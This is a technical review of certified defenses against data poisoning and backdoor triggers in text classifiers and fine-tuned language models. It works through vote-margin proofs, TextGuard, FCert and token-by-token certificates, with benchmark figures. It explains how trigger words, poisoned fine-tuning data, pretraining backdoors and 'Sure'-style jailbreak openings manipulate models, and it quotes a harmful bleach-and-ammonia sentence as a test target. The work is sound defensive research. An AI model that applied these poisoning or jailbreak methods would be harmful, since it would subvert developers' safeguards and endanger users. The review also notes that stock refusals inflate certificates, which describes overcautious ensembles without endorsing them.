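The budget here is the trigger size t, the number of different words in the trigger. Repeating a word or putting the trigger in more texts doesn't increase t.

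### The largest trigger a vote can withstand

A trigger of t words corrupts at most t groups and so changes at most t votes. As in DPA, each changed vote can cut the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning class y has M_y votes and any other class c has M_c, the winner stays ahead if

t ≤ (M_y − max(M_c + b_c)) / 2,

where the maximum runs over all other classes and b_c is 1 if class c would win a tie against y and 0 otherwise. The certified trigger size is the right-hand side, rounded down.

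AG's News is a dataset of news reports in four classes, numbered here as World (1), Sports (2), Business (3) and Sci/Tech (4). In an example with seven classifiers, five vote for Business, one for Sports and one for Sci/Tech. Sports would win a tie against Business, so the tie-adjusted margin is 5 − (1 + 1) = 3 and the certified trigger size is 1. Two trigger words in different groups could move two votes from Business to Sports, and Sports would then win the 3 to 3 tie. If World had received the five votes instead, it would win a tie against Sports, and the certified trigger size would be 2.

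Unlike a DPA certificate, this one still holds if the trigger would also fool a cleanly trained model. Trigger words in a new text reach at most t classifiers, whatever those classifiers learned in training. But the proof assumes that the attacker only inserts trigger words and rearranges the text. An attacker who rewrites texts freely can change the sub-texts in every group.

Because one trigger corrupts the same groups for every test text, Pei and colleagues also compute a collective certificate, called joint certification. For each possible set of t groups, they assume that those classifiers vote as harmfully as possible on every text, and they count the predictions that remain correct. The lowest count across all sets is the guarantee. Suppose a two-class vote is 5 to 2. A two-word trigger can overturn it only if both words fall in groups that voted for the winner, as they do in 10 of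 the 21 possible pairs. Other texts will be vulnerable to other pairs, but the attacker has to choose one pair for all texts. With seven groups, the defender can check every combination, since there are only 35 ways to choose three of them. On HSOL with seven groups, joint certification raised certified accuracy for two-word triggers from 33.3% to 40.0%.

### Certified accuracy on three datasets

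Pei and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for each group. The table shows joint certified accuracy on HSOL with seven groups. It covers only texts outside the attacker's target class, since those are the ones the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

| Poisoned training texts | No trigger | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, labels correct | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
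| 10%, relabelled as the target class | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| 20%, relabelled | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| 30%, relabelled | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

Without a defense, accuracy on these texts was about 97% with no trigger and 0.08% with a single trigger word. With seven groups, the guarantee is substantial against one trigger word but weak against three.

With m groups, the defense can certify against triggers of up to (m − 1)/2 words, so three groups can certify one word, five can certify two and seven can certify three. For one-word triggers, the number of groups made little difference on HSOL. With 10% of the texts poisoned and relabelled, certified accuracy was 60.1% with three groups, 54% with five and 56.2% with seven. More groups are worthwhile only against longer triggers, and Pei and colleagues saw the same general pattern on SST-2 and AG's News. AG's News,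 which has 108,000 training texts, was large enough for nine groups to work well.

They also compared three word groups with DPA and bagging, which both divide the data by example. All figures are certified accuracy against a one-word trigger, with poisoned texts relabelled.

| Method | Texts poisoned | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1% | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Bagging | 1% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
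| TextGuard | 1% | 39.0% | 62.3% | 75.9% |
| DPA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 10% | 36.2% | 60.1% | 75.0% |

TextGuard was also faster to train because it needed only three models. On AG's News, training took 18 minutes, compared with seven hours for DPA's 3,000 models.

However, the table compares the methods only on attacks that suit TextGuard. DPA's certificate covers any changes an attacker makes to a limited number of texts. Three new training texts full of unusual words could affect all of TextGuard's groups, so its certificate wouldn't cover them, whereas a DPA radius of 3 would.

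### Short sub-texts and flipped labels

Splitting a text by word destroys much of its meaning. SST-2 reviews average 19 words, so with seven groups each classifier receives, on average, fewer than three words per review, out of order. In a review such as "not a bad journey at all", the words "not" and "bad" may end up in different groups. Certified accuracy is much higher on AG's News, probably because its texts are twice as long and a few words are often enough to identify a topic. Pei and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks such as question answering, where context is essential.

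The guarantee is also weaker than it appears when the attacker changes labels. It limits the damage from the trigger but not from the wrong labels, because it compares the poisoned classifier with one trained on a reference set that has no triggers but keeps the flipped labels. With no trigger in use, accuracy on HSOL fell from 82.9% to 39.0% when 30% of the texts were relabelled.

Pei and colleagues randomly chose which texts to relabel. The theorem holds whichever texts the attacker picks, but an attacker who chose them carefully could make the reference classifier less accurate, and the certified accuracies in the tables would then be too high. This problem doesn't arise for clean-label attacks, because the reference set is the clean data.

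As with DPA, a developer who has only the poisoned data can still use the proof. If the votes certify a prediction for two words, removing any two-word trigger from the training texts and the new text, while leaving the flipped labels in place, would not change the prediction.

### Defenses that work better than their proofs

Pei and colleagues built a second version of TextGuard that performs better in practice but gives up the certificate. It identifies words that strongly influence an ordinary classifier in many training texts and divides only those words among the groups. Every group keeps the other words in their original order. Each classifier then labels a new text using all of its words. This usually works because a classifier trained without the trigger is unlikely to react to it.

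They compared this version with five other defenses that have no proof. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on SST-2 when the attacker poisoned 20% of the training texts without changing labels. R-Adapter, which restricts how much the model can learn, was the best of the other five against all three attacks.

| Defense | Rare words | A fixed sentence | A sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
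| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 84.4% |
| R-Adapter | 10.8% | 97.0% | 55.9% |
| TextGuard, second version | 12.8% | 17.5% | 28.1% |

When the trigger was the fixed sentence "I watch this 3D movie", TextGuard cut the attack's success rate to 17.54%, while every other defense left it above 90%. The certificate does not cover this result, because a five-word trigger would need at least 11 groups and Pei and colleagues used nine. Letting the classifiers read whole texts appears to matter a great deal. When Pei and colleagues removed that feature in a test on HSOL, the success rate of the fixed-sentence attack rose from 10% to 78%.

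An attacker can also use a writing style as the trigger, which spreads the trigger over many ordinary words. This attack succeeded 68% of the time on SST-2 with the defense and 75% without it.

Splitting by example can also defend against attacks far beyond what its certificate covers. Gupta and Krishna tested DPA against clean-label attacks that succeeded every time on an undefended model. With 100 shards on SST-2, the success rate fell to 16.6%, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 86.9%. Their variant, Soft-DPA, did slightly better, with a 13.3% success rate and 87.7% accuracy. It relabels the training set using the base models' votes and then trains a single model on it, so running it takes about a hundredth of the compute needed for 100 voting models. Both methods were more effective than the other defenses tested, which included paraphrasing the training texts and a filter that removes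 unusual words.

DPA's certificate can't explain this, since almost 3,000 poisoned texts would put about 30 in every shard. A more likely explanation is that 30 examples are too few to teach a base model the trigger. The number of shards had to be large, because with only ten the attack still succeeded 88.3% of the time. Soft-DPA has no certificate, because its final model trains on every poisoned text.

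### Random noise in texts and weights

Other methods add random noise instead of dividing the data or the vocabulary. They certify the most common prediction among the noisy models, provided that the trigger is small enough for the noise to hide it.

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) randomly replaces words in the training and test texts with synonyms, favoring some synonyms over others according to how similar their meanings are. The budget is how much the trigger changes a text, and in the experiments it could extend to every word. When 10% of the SST-2 training texts contained meaningless inserted words, the attack succeeded 6.1% of the time, and Sun and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 88.6%. They report a certified accuracy of 82.9% in a second experiment with the same dataset, attack and poisoning rate.

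These certificates also need caution because the proof works only if noise can make a clean text and a triggered one hard to tell apart. Replacing words with synonyms may do this when the trigger is itself a choice of synonyms. It can't remove an inserted trigger such as "cf", so it is unclear how the proof covers that attack.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses backdoors that are already in a pretrained model when a developer downloads it. TextGuard's proof doesn't apply to these, because all its classifiers start from the same pretrained model. He and colleagues add noise to some of the model's weights during fine-tuning, then have 20 noisy copies of it vote. They also edit each new text at random, concentrating on the passages that most affect the model's output, since these may contain the trigger.

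Their budget is the share of a text's tokens that the trigger changes, and it doesn't limit how much training data the attacker poisoned. If random editing changes each trigger token with probability ω, it changes all n of them with probability ω^n. The certificate requires

p − (1 − ω^n) > 0.5,

where p is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning answer. If all 20 copies agree, p is about 0.86 at 95% confidence. With ω = 0.9, the certificate then covers four trigger tokens but not five.

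This proof assumes that, for a text without a trigger, the noisy copies together give the same answer as an unpoisoned model. He et al. argue that a small enough learning rate makes this approximately true, but the defender has no clean model to check it against. On SST-2, they report an average certified radius of 34.9% of a text's tokens, compared with 27.5% for TextGuard. Yet one attack on the pretrained model succeeded 45.1% of the time against their defense and 52.6% of the time against TextGuard. Success rates that high are hard to reconcile with such large radii unless the proofs' assumptions often fail.

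### Classifiers built from a handful of examples

Some developers classify texts using only a few labelled examples of each class. They use a large pretrained model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and compare the vectors of new texts with those of the labelled examples. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies this few-shot classification. The attacker's budget is the number of labelled examples they can replace, either in each class or in total.

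FCert measures the distance from the new text's feature vector to that of each example. For each class, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest and predicts the class with the lowest average. With five examples per class and the default setting, only the middle distance remains. Suppose the distances for two classes are:

| Class | Distances, in order | Middle distance |
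|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2, 3, 3, 4, 9 | 3 |
| Politics | 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 |

FCert predicts sport. An attacker who replaces one example in each class can raise sport's median distance to at most 4 and lower that of politics to no less than 7, so the prediction holds. With two replacements in each class, sport's median distance can rise as high as 9 and that of politics can fall as low as 5, so the attacker can change the prediction. The certified radius is therefore one example per class, or 20% of the data. When the classes are further apart, the radius can reach two of the five examples in each class.

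Wang and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without further assumptions. They tested FCert on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 online posts on 20 topics, with feature vectors from Google and OpenAI models. FCert had higher certified accuracy than DPA, bagging and a nearest-neighbour vote. It tolerates a large share of poisoned examples because most of the learning happens in pretraining, so the proof assumes the pretrained model is clean. The proof also doesn't cover triggers in the text being classified, which would change the distances to every example at once.

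## How can a fine-tuned language model be certified token by token?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, picking each token from a fixed vocabulary of often about 50,000. Choosing the next token is therefore a classification problem with many classes, and base models can vote on it just as they vote on the topic of a news report. Voting on whole responses is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^100 possible responses of 100 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker's method, published in February 2026, was the first to certify generated text against poisoning. It builds the certificate for a response from the votes on its tokens.

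### One copy of the model per shard

The method protects fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a general-purpose pretrained model on examples of the behaviour they want. The poisoning budget is measured in these examples. Each example is a prompt with the desired answer in supervised fine-tuning, or a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, in preference training.

1. Split the fine-tuning examples into S shards.
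2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each shard.
3. Give every copy the prompt and let each one vote for the next token.
4. Add the winning token to the response, give the longer text back to every copy and vote again. Stop when the winning token is the one that marks the end of a response.

Training the ensemble need not take more compute than training a single model. Ghitu and Wicker use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged, so the copies can share most of their weights. In their preference-training tests, they trained each of 20 copies for a twentieth as many steps as the single model used for comparison. Running the ensemble does take more compute, because every token requires S votes.

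As with images, an example's shard must depend only on that example. Cutting a list of examples into equal blocks would break the proof, because inserting one example at the top would push another across every boundary, changing every shard. In preference data, an attacker who swaps which answer is marked as better has replaced one example with another, which normally counts as two changes. If the hash ignores the marking, the swapped example stays in its shard and counts as one change, like the flipped labels in Levine and Feizi's variant for trusted images.

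### A changed quantity and a dangerous mixture

Ghitu and Wicker use two pairs of answers to show why text needs two kinds of guarantee. In the first pair, the original answer is an instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulfate to a solution and heat it to 60 °C. The altered answer has 2.2 g of a different copper compound and 59 °C. A single wrong digit could spoil the experiment, so the defender wants to prove stability, meaning that no token changes.

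The second pair is about cleaning a kitchen counter. The safe answer recommends bleach and water, while the harmful one tells the reader to mix bleach with ammonia, which releases toxic gas. The safe answer starts with "You" and the harmful one with "To". Under stability, a change from "You" to "To" counts as a successful attack, even though many harmless answers start with "To". Validity instead means ruling out the instruction to mix the two chemicals, which is what the defender wants.

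To state both formally, let D be the fine-tuning data and F_D the ensemble trained on them.

- **Stability.** Token i of the response to prompt x is stable for budget k if F_D′ produces the same token i as F_D for every dataset D′ within k changes of D.
- **Validity.** Let t₁, t₂, …, t_T be the tokens of a harmful sentence. Position i is valid for budget k if, for every D′ within k changes of D, the token that F_D′ produces after the text x, t₁, …, t_(i−1) is not t_i.

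The validity definition starts from the harmful sentence's opening words, even if the ensemble would never generate them. Ghitu and Wicker also define a radius as the smallest budget with which an attack can succeed, which is one more than the certified radius.

### Making a harmful token win

The vote margin is enough to certify that a token is stable. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which finds the fewest votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win.

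Take 20 copies that cast ten votes for token A, six for B and four for C. The attacker wants a harmful token T, which has no votes. A leads B by four, so the margin rule certifies A against only one change, since two changes could bring A and B level at eight votes each. Making T win takes six changes:

| | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| After moving four votes from A to T | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
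| After moving one more from A and one from B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Five changes cannot make T win. They would give T at most five votes, so for T even to tie, A would have to lose five votes and B one. That is six votes, and five changes can remove only five. With fewer changes, T would gain fewer votes, and A and B would have to lose more. The certified radius for validity is therefore 5, compared with 1 for stability.

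In 2022, Wu and colleagues proved a rule for which actions an attacker can force on a policy. The rule works for any such vote, with tokens in place of actions. K changes are enough to force a token T if the votes that T's rivals would have to lose add up to no more than K. For a single vote, this rule gives the same answer as Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee, although they write that they know of no earlier formal guarantees against targeted attacks.

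Voting theorists had studied the problem much earlier. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) asked how many voters someone must bribe to make a favoured candidate win. When the candidate with the most first choices wins, a computer can find the answer quickly, even if some votes carry more weight than others. If the weighted voters also charge different prices, the problem becomes NP-complete. Copies of a language model have equal weight, and the usual worst-case assumption is that an attacker needs only one poisoned example to control any copy's vote.

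How much validity adds to stability depends on how the votes are distributed. The table assumes 20 copies, no votes for the harmful token, and ties broken in the attacker's favor.

| Votes | Changes that the winner is sure to withstand | Changes needed to make the harmful token win |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for one token | 9 | 10 |
| 10, 6 and 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 10, 9 and 1 | 0 | 7 |
| One each for 20 tokens | 0 | 1 |

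A near-tie between two harmless tokens rules out any stability certificate, but it still protects well against a third token, because the attacker has to reduce the votes for both leading tokens. If the votes are scattered over many tokens, neither guarantee is useful.

### The formula as printed

TPA arrives at its number by following the attack in phases. It sorts the vote counts from highest to lowest as V[0], V[1], V[2] and so on, and defines Δ[j] = V[j] − V[j+1], the drop from one count to the next. Φ[s] is T's starting votes plus the first s drops, and is meant to be the number of votes T holds once the attacker has brought the top s tokens down to the level of the next one. The last phase, s*, is the first for which Φ[s] exceeds V[s], which means T has overtaken the tokens that the attacker hasn't touched. The answer is

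r = Φ[s* − 1] + ⌊(V_s* − Φ[s* − 1] + 1) · s* / (s* + 1)⌋.

The second term covers the last phase, in which s* tokens are tied and T is still at or below them. Each moved vote raises T by one and lowers the average of the tied tokens by 1/s*, so the gap closes by (s* + 1)/s* per vote. In the example, Φ[1] is 4, which doesn't exceed B's 6, and Φ[2] is at least 6, which exceeds C's 4. So s* is 2, and r = 4 + ⌊(6 − 4 + 1) · 2/3⌋ = 6, which matches the direct count.

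The formula needs careful reading, because a programmer who copied it literally could get other numbers:

- V with a subscript counts from one and V with square brackets counts from zero. V_2 is the second-highest count, B's six votes. Using V[2], which is C's four, would give r = 4.
- When two tokens come down together, each drop of one releases two votes. The printed Δ[j] leaves out this multiplication. That makes no difference in the example, but if 200 copies split 60, 60, 40 and 40, the formula gives 36 when the true minimum is 40. The lower number is still safe to use.
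- r is the number of votes T ends up with. If T had some at the start, the defender has to subtract them. With ten votes for A, six for B and four for T, the formula gives 7, but three changes are enough to bring T level with A at seven each. Reading r as a number of changes would overstate the protection.
- The theorem covers budgets smaller than r. The restatement in the appendix includes r itself, which can't be right, since six changes succeed in the example.

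Checking K = 1, 2, 3 and so on with Wu and colleagues' rule gives the exact minimum and avoids all four problems.

### From one token to a whole response

A quantity such as "2.3g" usually spans several tokens, so certifying it means certifying several consecutive votes. Each vote's certificate assumes that the earlier tokens haven't changed. After each vote, every copy receives the winning token, so they all continue the same text. If "Add" wins the vote for the first word, a copy that voted for "Pipette" still votes on what should follow "Add".

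Here are some invented votes for the start of the chemistry answer, from 20 copies:

| Token | Votes for the winner and runner-up | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 18 and 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 19 and 1 | 8 |
| . | 20 and 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 and 8 | 1 |
| g | 20 and 0 | 9 |

As with a policy's route, the weakest step sets the radius for the whole, so the five tokens together have a radius of 1. That is the best possible result if one poisoned example can control a copy, since changing the digit changes the response. For a budget of five, the certificate has a horizon of three tokens, which ends just before the digit, the most important token.

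An appendix to the paper describes a shortcut for measuring stability: each copy writes its full answer once, and the defender compares the stored answers. Each stored answer depends on only one shard, so counting the votes at each position is still sound. But the copies no longer share a prefix, so the winning tokens at successive positions may not form a sentence. For example, if some copies begin "You should clean" and others "First, you should clean", the same words will fall at different positions. Producing readable text by voting requires either the shared prefix or votes on longer pieces of text.

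### Testing a sentence the model hasn't written

The votes behind a safe answer give little information about a harmful one, because they show how likely the copies are to write "bleach and water" but not what they would write after "Mix bleach with". The defender therefore supplies the beginning of the harmful sentence and collects each copy's vote for the next token. This text is the same whatever the attacker does, so every unpoisoned copy votes as it would without the attack, and the counting proof applies at each position.

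For a four-token harmful sentence, the 20 copies might vote as follows:

| Text supplied after the prompt | Harmful next token | Its votes | Votes for other tokens | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Mix | 0 | 10, 6 and 4 | 6 |
| Mix | bleach | 6 | 9 and 5 | 2 |
| Mix bleach | with | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Mix bleach with | ammonia | 0 | 19 and 1 | 10 |

Ghitu and Wicker define the radius of a sequence as the lowest radius among its tokens, for both validity and stability. In this example that gives no protection, because "with" is the natural word after "Mix bleach". The definition requires that the ensemble never continue the harmful sentence, no matter how much of it is already there. This very strict requirement makes sense if users can write the opening of the answer themselves. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by getting the model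 to start with "Sure" instead of "Sorry".

Preventing the ensemble from writing the whole sentence on its own is much easier. The attacker would have to win all four votes with the same poisoned data, and winning the vote on "ammonia" alone takes ten changes, so a budget of nine or fewer cannot produce the full sentence. The guarantee for the whole sentence therefore comes from the highest value in the table, and using the lowest would leave out most of the protection.

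Either way, the proof covers one exact string of tokens at one position. If the response opened with "Sure." before the harmful sentence, or if the sentence named the ammonia first, the copies would receive different text and the defender would need a new set of votes.

Certifying validity also takes more computation than certifying stability. An ensemble already counts the votes on its own response in order to write it, so a stability certificate takes almost no extra work. A validity certificate needs separate votes for each harmful sentence. Ghitu and Wicker prompt every copy again at every position, so checking a 60-token sentence with 20 copies takes 1,200 prompts. Since the sentence is known in advance, each copy should be able to process all 60 positions in a single pass, as language models do in training, which would save most of this work.

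### Voting on phrases

Token-by-token voting is slow because all the copies must finish each token before any of them can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker instead let each copy write m tokens on its own, and the copies then vote on the whole phrase. The winning phrase becomes the next part of the response, and every copy continues from there.

The same proof works with phrases in place of classes. A poisoned example still affects only one copy, which casts one vote however many of the phrase's m tokens change. With five-token phrases, the method compares the copies' outputs only a fifth as often as with single tokens, and validity checks on the 60-token sentence take 240 prompts instead of 1,200. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens. At m = 1 the method is the same as voting on tokens, and when m is the full length of the response, the votes are split among too many versions.

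Whether the radius rises or falls depends on how the copies' outputs differ. Suppose each of five tokens wins by 17 votes to 3, giving each a radius of 6. If the same three copies differ from the majority every time and output the same alternative, the phrase also wins by 17 to 3 and the radius stays at 6. But if a different three copies differ at each token, only five copies output the full winning phrase. If the other 15 split evenly among five other versions, with three votes each, the margin is two votes and the radius drops to 0.

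Voting on phrases can also give a larger certified radius than voting on single tokens. In the chemistry answer, the digit 3 won by only 12 votes to 8. If the other eight copies all choose the digit 2 but then write four different phrases, with two votes for each, the winning phrase leads by 12 to 2 and the radius rises from 1 to 4. An attacker would then have to make a phrase win from two votes instead of eight.

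Scattered votes are dangerous for validity too. If all 20 copies write different harmless phrases, an attacker who controls two of them can make both write the same harmful phrase, which then wins with two votes because every other phrase has at most one.

### What has to be true for the proof to hold

As in the earlier methods, training and the choice of tokens must be repeatable, and decisions that affect all the shards must not depend on data an attacker can change. For one test, Ghitu and Wicker kept only training examples for the top 150 software tools in a dataset. If a developer picks the tools by counting examples, one added example could move a tool into the top 150, which would add all of that tool's other examples to the training data, across many shards. The developer must either fix the list beforehand or define the budget in terms of changes to the filtered data. Learning rates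 and other settings tuned on the full dataset need similar care.

As with policies, votes counted on ordinary inputs don't apply to a prompt that contains a backdoor trigger. Certifying validity therefore requires checking each harmful sentence again for every new prompt.

The most important assumption is that the pretrained model hasn't been poisoned. All the copies start from it, and the budget doesn't count changes to its training data, so one attack during pretraining could alter all 20 votes. The certificate would still hold for fine-tuning, because k changes to the fine-tuning examples would leave the output the same, but that output might already be the one the attacker wanted.

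Souly and colleagues, who used 250 documents to plant backdoors during pretraining, didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They think further training on clean data may remove backdoors in some settings, but they also cite experiments suggesting that backdoors which make a model useless on command persist through supervised fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. Extending the same proof to pretraining would require pretraining a separate model on each shard of the pretraining data.

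The shared pretrained model also largely explains why the copies agree. Each copy can already write fluent text before it sees its shard, while base image classifiers trained from scratch have only a few dozen pictures to learn from. Copies that learned nothing from fine-tuning would all vote the same way, so a large radius has to come with evidence that the fine-tuning worked.

Finally, the count assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a copy. If changing any copy's token in the 10, 6 and 4 vote took at least three poisoned examples, making T win would take at least 18 instead of six. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this kind of calculation for flipped labels and also looked for the fewest flips that would put one chosen class ahead of all the others.

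To keep the search fast, the method requires the chosen class to overtake only the original winner. This provably gives the right answer to whether any class can take over, but it may underestimate the number of changes needed for one particular target to win. In the 10, 6 and 4 vote, five changes could bring T level with A at five votes each while B still has six. The bound for a harmful token is therefore valid but pessimistic.

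The harder problem is finding how many poisoned examples each copy can withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact method doesn't cover ordinary networks. They note that, for these networks, bounds on the trained parameters can become too loose to use within a few training steps, especially when there are many classes. A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary.

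## How strong are the certificates measured on language models?

Ghitu and Wicker tested their method on models of one to four billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They certified an agent's choice of software tools and the replies of models trained on human preferences. They also poisoned the preference data to measure how well voting works against a real attack.

### Tool calls with 500 copies

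An agent uses a tool by writing a short structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples from Toucan, a dataset of tool calls, into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open one-billion-parameter model, on each shard.

The validity certificates counted every other valid tool call as harmful. This makes validity almost the same as stability, because the attacker's easiest target is usually the runner-up.

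Ghitu and Wicker report a median radius of 249. Their radii are one higher than certified radii, so the typical call withstands 248 changed examples, about 0.5% of the data. The maximum radius for 500 copies is 250, so the typical vote was nearly unanimous.

The ensemble called the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The copies had therefore learned from their shards, and their agreement doesn't come only from the pretrained model they share. But a third of the calls were wrong despite the large radii. Ghitu and Wicker don't report how many calls were both correct and certified. At least half had a radius of 249 or more and 67% were correct, so the share that were correct with a radius that large could be from 17% to 67%. They also don't give the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much sharding reduced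 accuracy.

### The cost of 500 votes

Running the copies one after another on one GPU took about 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel could bring the wait back to 0.3 seconds but would still take 500 times as much computation.

One variant freezes the first 13 of the model's 16 layers and trains only the last three. All the copies share the frozen layers' output, so only the last three layers have to run 500 times. This made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, reducing the time per answer to roughly 25 seconds. However, training fewer layers made the copies less accurate and less likely to agree. Accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163, which is what a vote of 413 to 87 would give.

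### Free text with 20 copies

For free text, Ghitu and Wicker used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations, each with two possible final replies, one marked as better. They split it into 20 shards and trained three models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the other. With 20 copies, no vote can have a certified radius above nine.

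The table shows how often the first token of a reply was certified as stable, and the average horizon in tokens.

| Model | Voting method | First token, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Horizon, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Majority | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Majority | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
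| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Majority | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

The stability horizon of eight tokens in the paper's abstract is for run-off voting and an attacker who can change one example. With majority voting and an attacker who can change nine, the average certified text is at most half a token long.

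### A run-off between the top two

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) developed run-off voting for image classifiers. The two options with the most votes go into a second round, where every base model, including those that first chose another option, votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Take the earlier example in which 20 copies cast 10 votes for token A, 6 for B and 4 for C. A majority vote has a certified radius of 1. Suppose that A would beat either rival by 14 to 6 in a run-off, and that A loses all ties. An attacker can try to defeat A in three ways:

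- Make B win the run-off. This takes four changes, which bring A and B level at 10 each.
- Push A into third place in the first round. Moving two votes from A to B and two from A to C does this, because A and C are then level at six.
- Get C into the run-off in place of B. One vote moved from B to C is enough for that, but C then has to beat A, which takes four changes.

The certified radius is therefore 3. But a run-off can also lower the radius. If all six of B's voters scored C above A, then A and C would tie at 10 votes each in a run-off, and the attacker would need only one change, to get C into the run-off.

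On images, run-off voting raised certified accuracy by at most about five percentage points over Deep Partition Aggregation and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The gains on language models were much larger. For Gemma2-2B with a budget of seven, the share of certified first tokens rose from 26.8% to 72.5%.

This is probably because the copies sample their first votes at random, while the run-off compares their scores directly. Suppose every copy gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "You" a probability of 0.4. The sampled vote might be 11 to 9, which has a radius of 0. In the run-off, all 20 copies choose "I". The radius rises only to 5, because an attacker with six changes could push "I" into third place in the first round.

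### Nine examples out of 147,000

Nine changes amount to about 0.006% of the HH-RLHF training set. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) drew 10% of that set and obtained up to 14,689 usable cases, so the full set has at least about 147,000 pairs. Replacing a pair normally counts as two changes, so a budget of nine covers only four replacements.

The tool-calling certificates cover a share of the training data about 80 times as large because the shards are smaller. A vote can certify at most a share of one half divided by the number of examples per shard, which is 0.5% for shards of 100 examples and 0.007% for shards of about 7,300. As with robot demonstrations, certifying against 1% would require shards of fewer than 50 pairs, and nobody has shown that a model can learn preferences from so few.

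### Keeping a harmful reply out

To measure validity, Ghitu and Wicker needed a harmful text for each prompt, so they used one of the two replies in the dataset, which they describe as helpful but potentially unsafe. Fu and colleagues explain that annotators judged some pairs of replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, so some of these "harmful" texts may only be less helpful.

The next table gives the results for each prompt separately and for the multi-turn certificate, which considers 100 prompts together.

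| Model | Certificate | First token, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Horizon, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Each prompt | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.78 | 19.34 | 9.21 |
| OLMo-1B | 100 together | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 26.13 | 24.96 | 22.85 |
| Gemma2-2B | Each prompt | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.49 | 18.45 | 8.19 |
| Gemma2-2B | 100 together | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 25.56 | 24.25 | 21.52 |
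| Qwen1.5-4B | Each prompt | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.43 | 21.84 | 8.56 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100 together | 100% | 100% | 92.6% | 26.64 | 24.91 | 21.16 |

Certifying validity instead of stability helps most at moderate poisoning budgets. For Gemma2-2B and a budget of five, majority voting certified 45.2% of first tokens as stable and 98.5% as safe from the harmful token. The gap is smaller at a budget of nine, because both guarantees then need a nearly unanimous vote. The validity tests also used a lower sampling temperature (0.15 instead of 0.25), which may explain some of the gap.

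The reported validity horizons need a more cautious reading, because they are probably not runs of consecutive safe tokens. Ghitu and Wicker describe them as the length of text before an attacker can induce the harmful sequence. Their formula, however, gives the last position at which the ensemble departs from the harmful text, even if the ensemble would have matched that text at earlier positions. A run of 20 departures is unlikely, because many words in a sentence are easy to predict from the words before them. If the ensemble matched just one token in five, independently at each position, such a run would happen only about 1% of the time.

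### Stock refusals

In a further test with OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B, the copies voted on phrases of five tokens. The first two phrases of a reply were about as stable as in token-by-token voting, but later phrases were more stable. This is surprising at first, since the outputs of separately trained models should diverge as a reply gets longer.

Ghitu and Wicker found that the copies often gave no answer or the same stock refusal, such as an apology for not being able to help with that information. They add that the effect grows when each copy has less data to learn from. Refusing is the right response to a dangerous request, but an ensemble that refused every request would get perfect certificates. The paper doesn't measure how helpful the certified replies were.

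### A limit on how many prompts fall together

Ghitu and Wicker's multi-turn certificate is a collective certificate for conversations in which a user questions a dangerous answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" They argue that an attacker succeeds only if the model keeps the poisoned answer through every turn, and that this spreads the attacker's budget more thinly.

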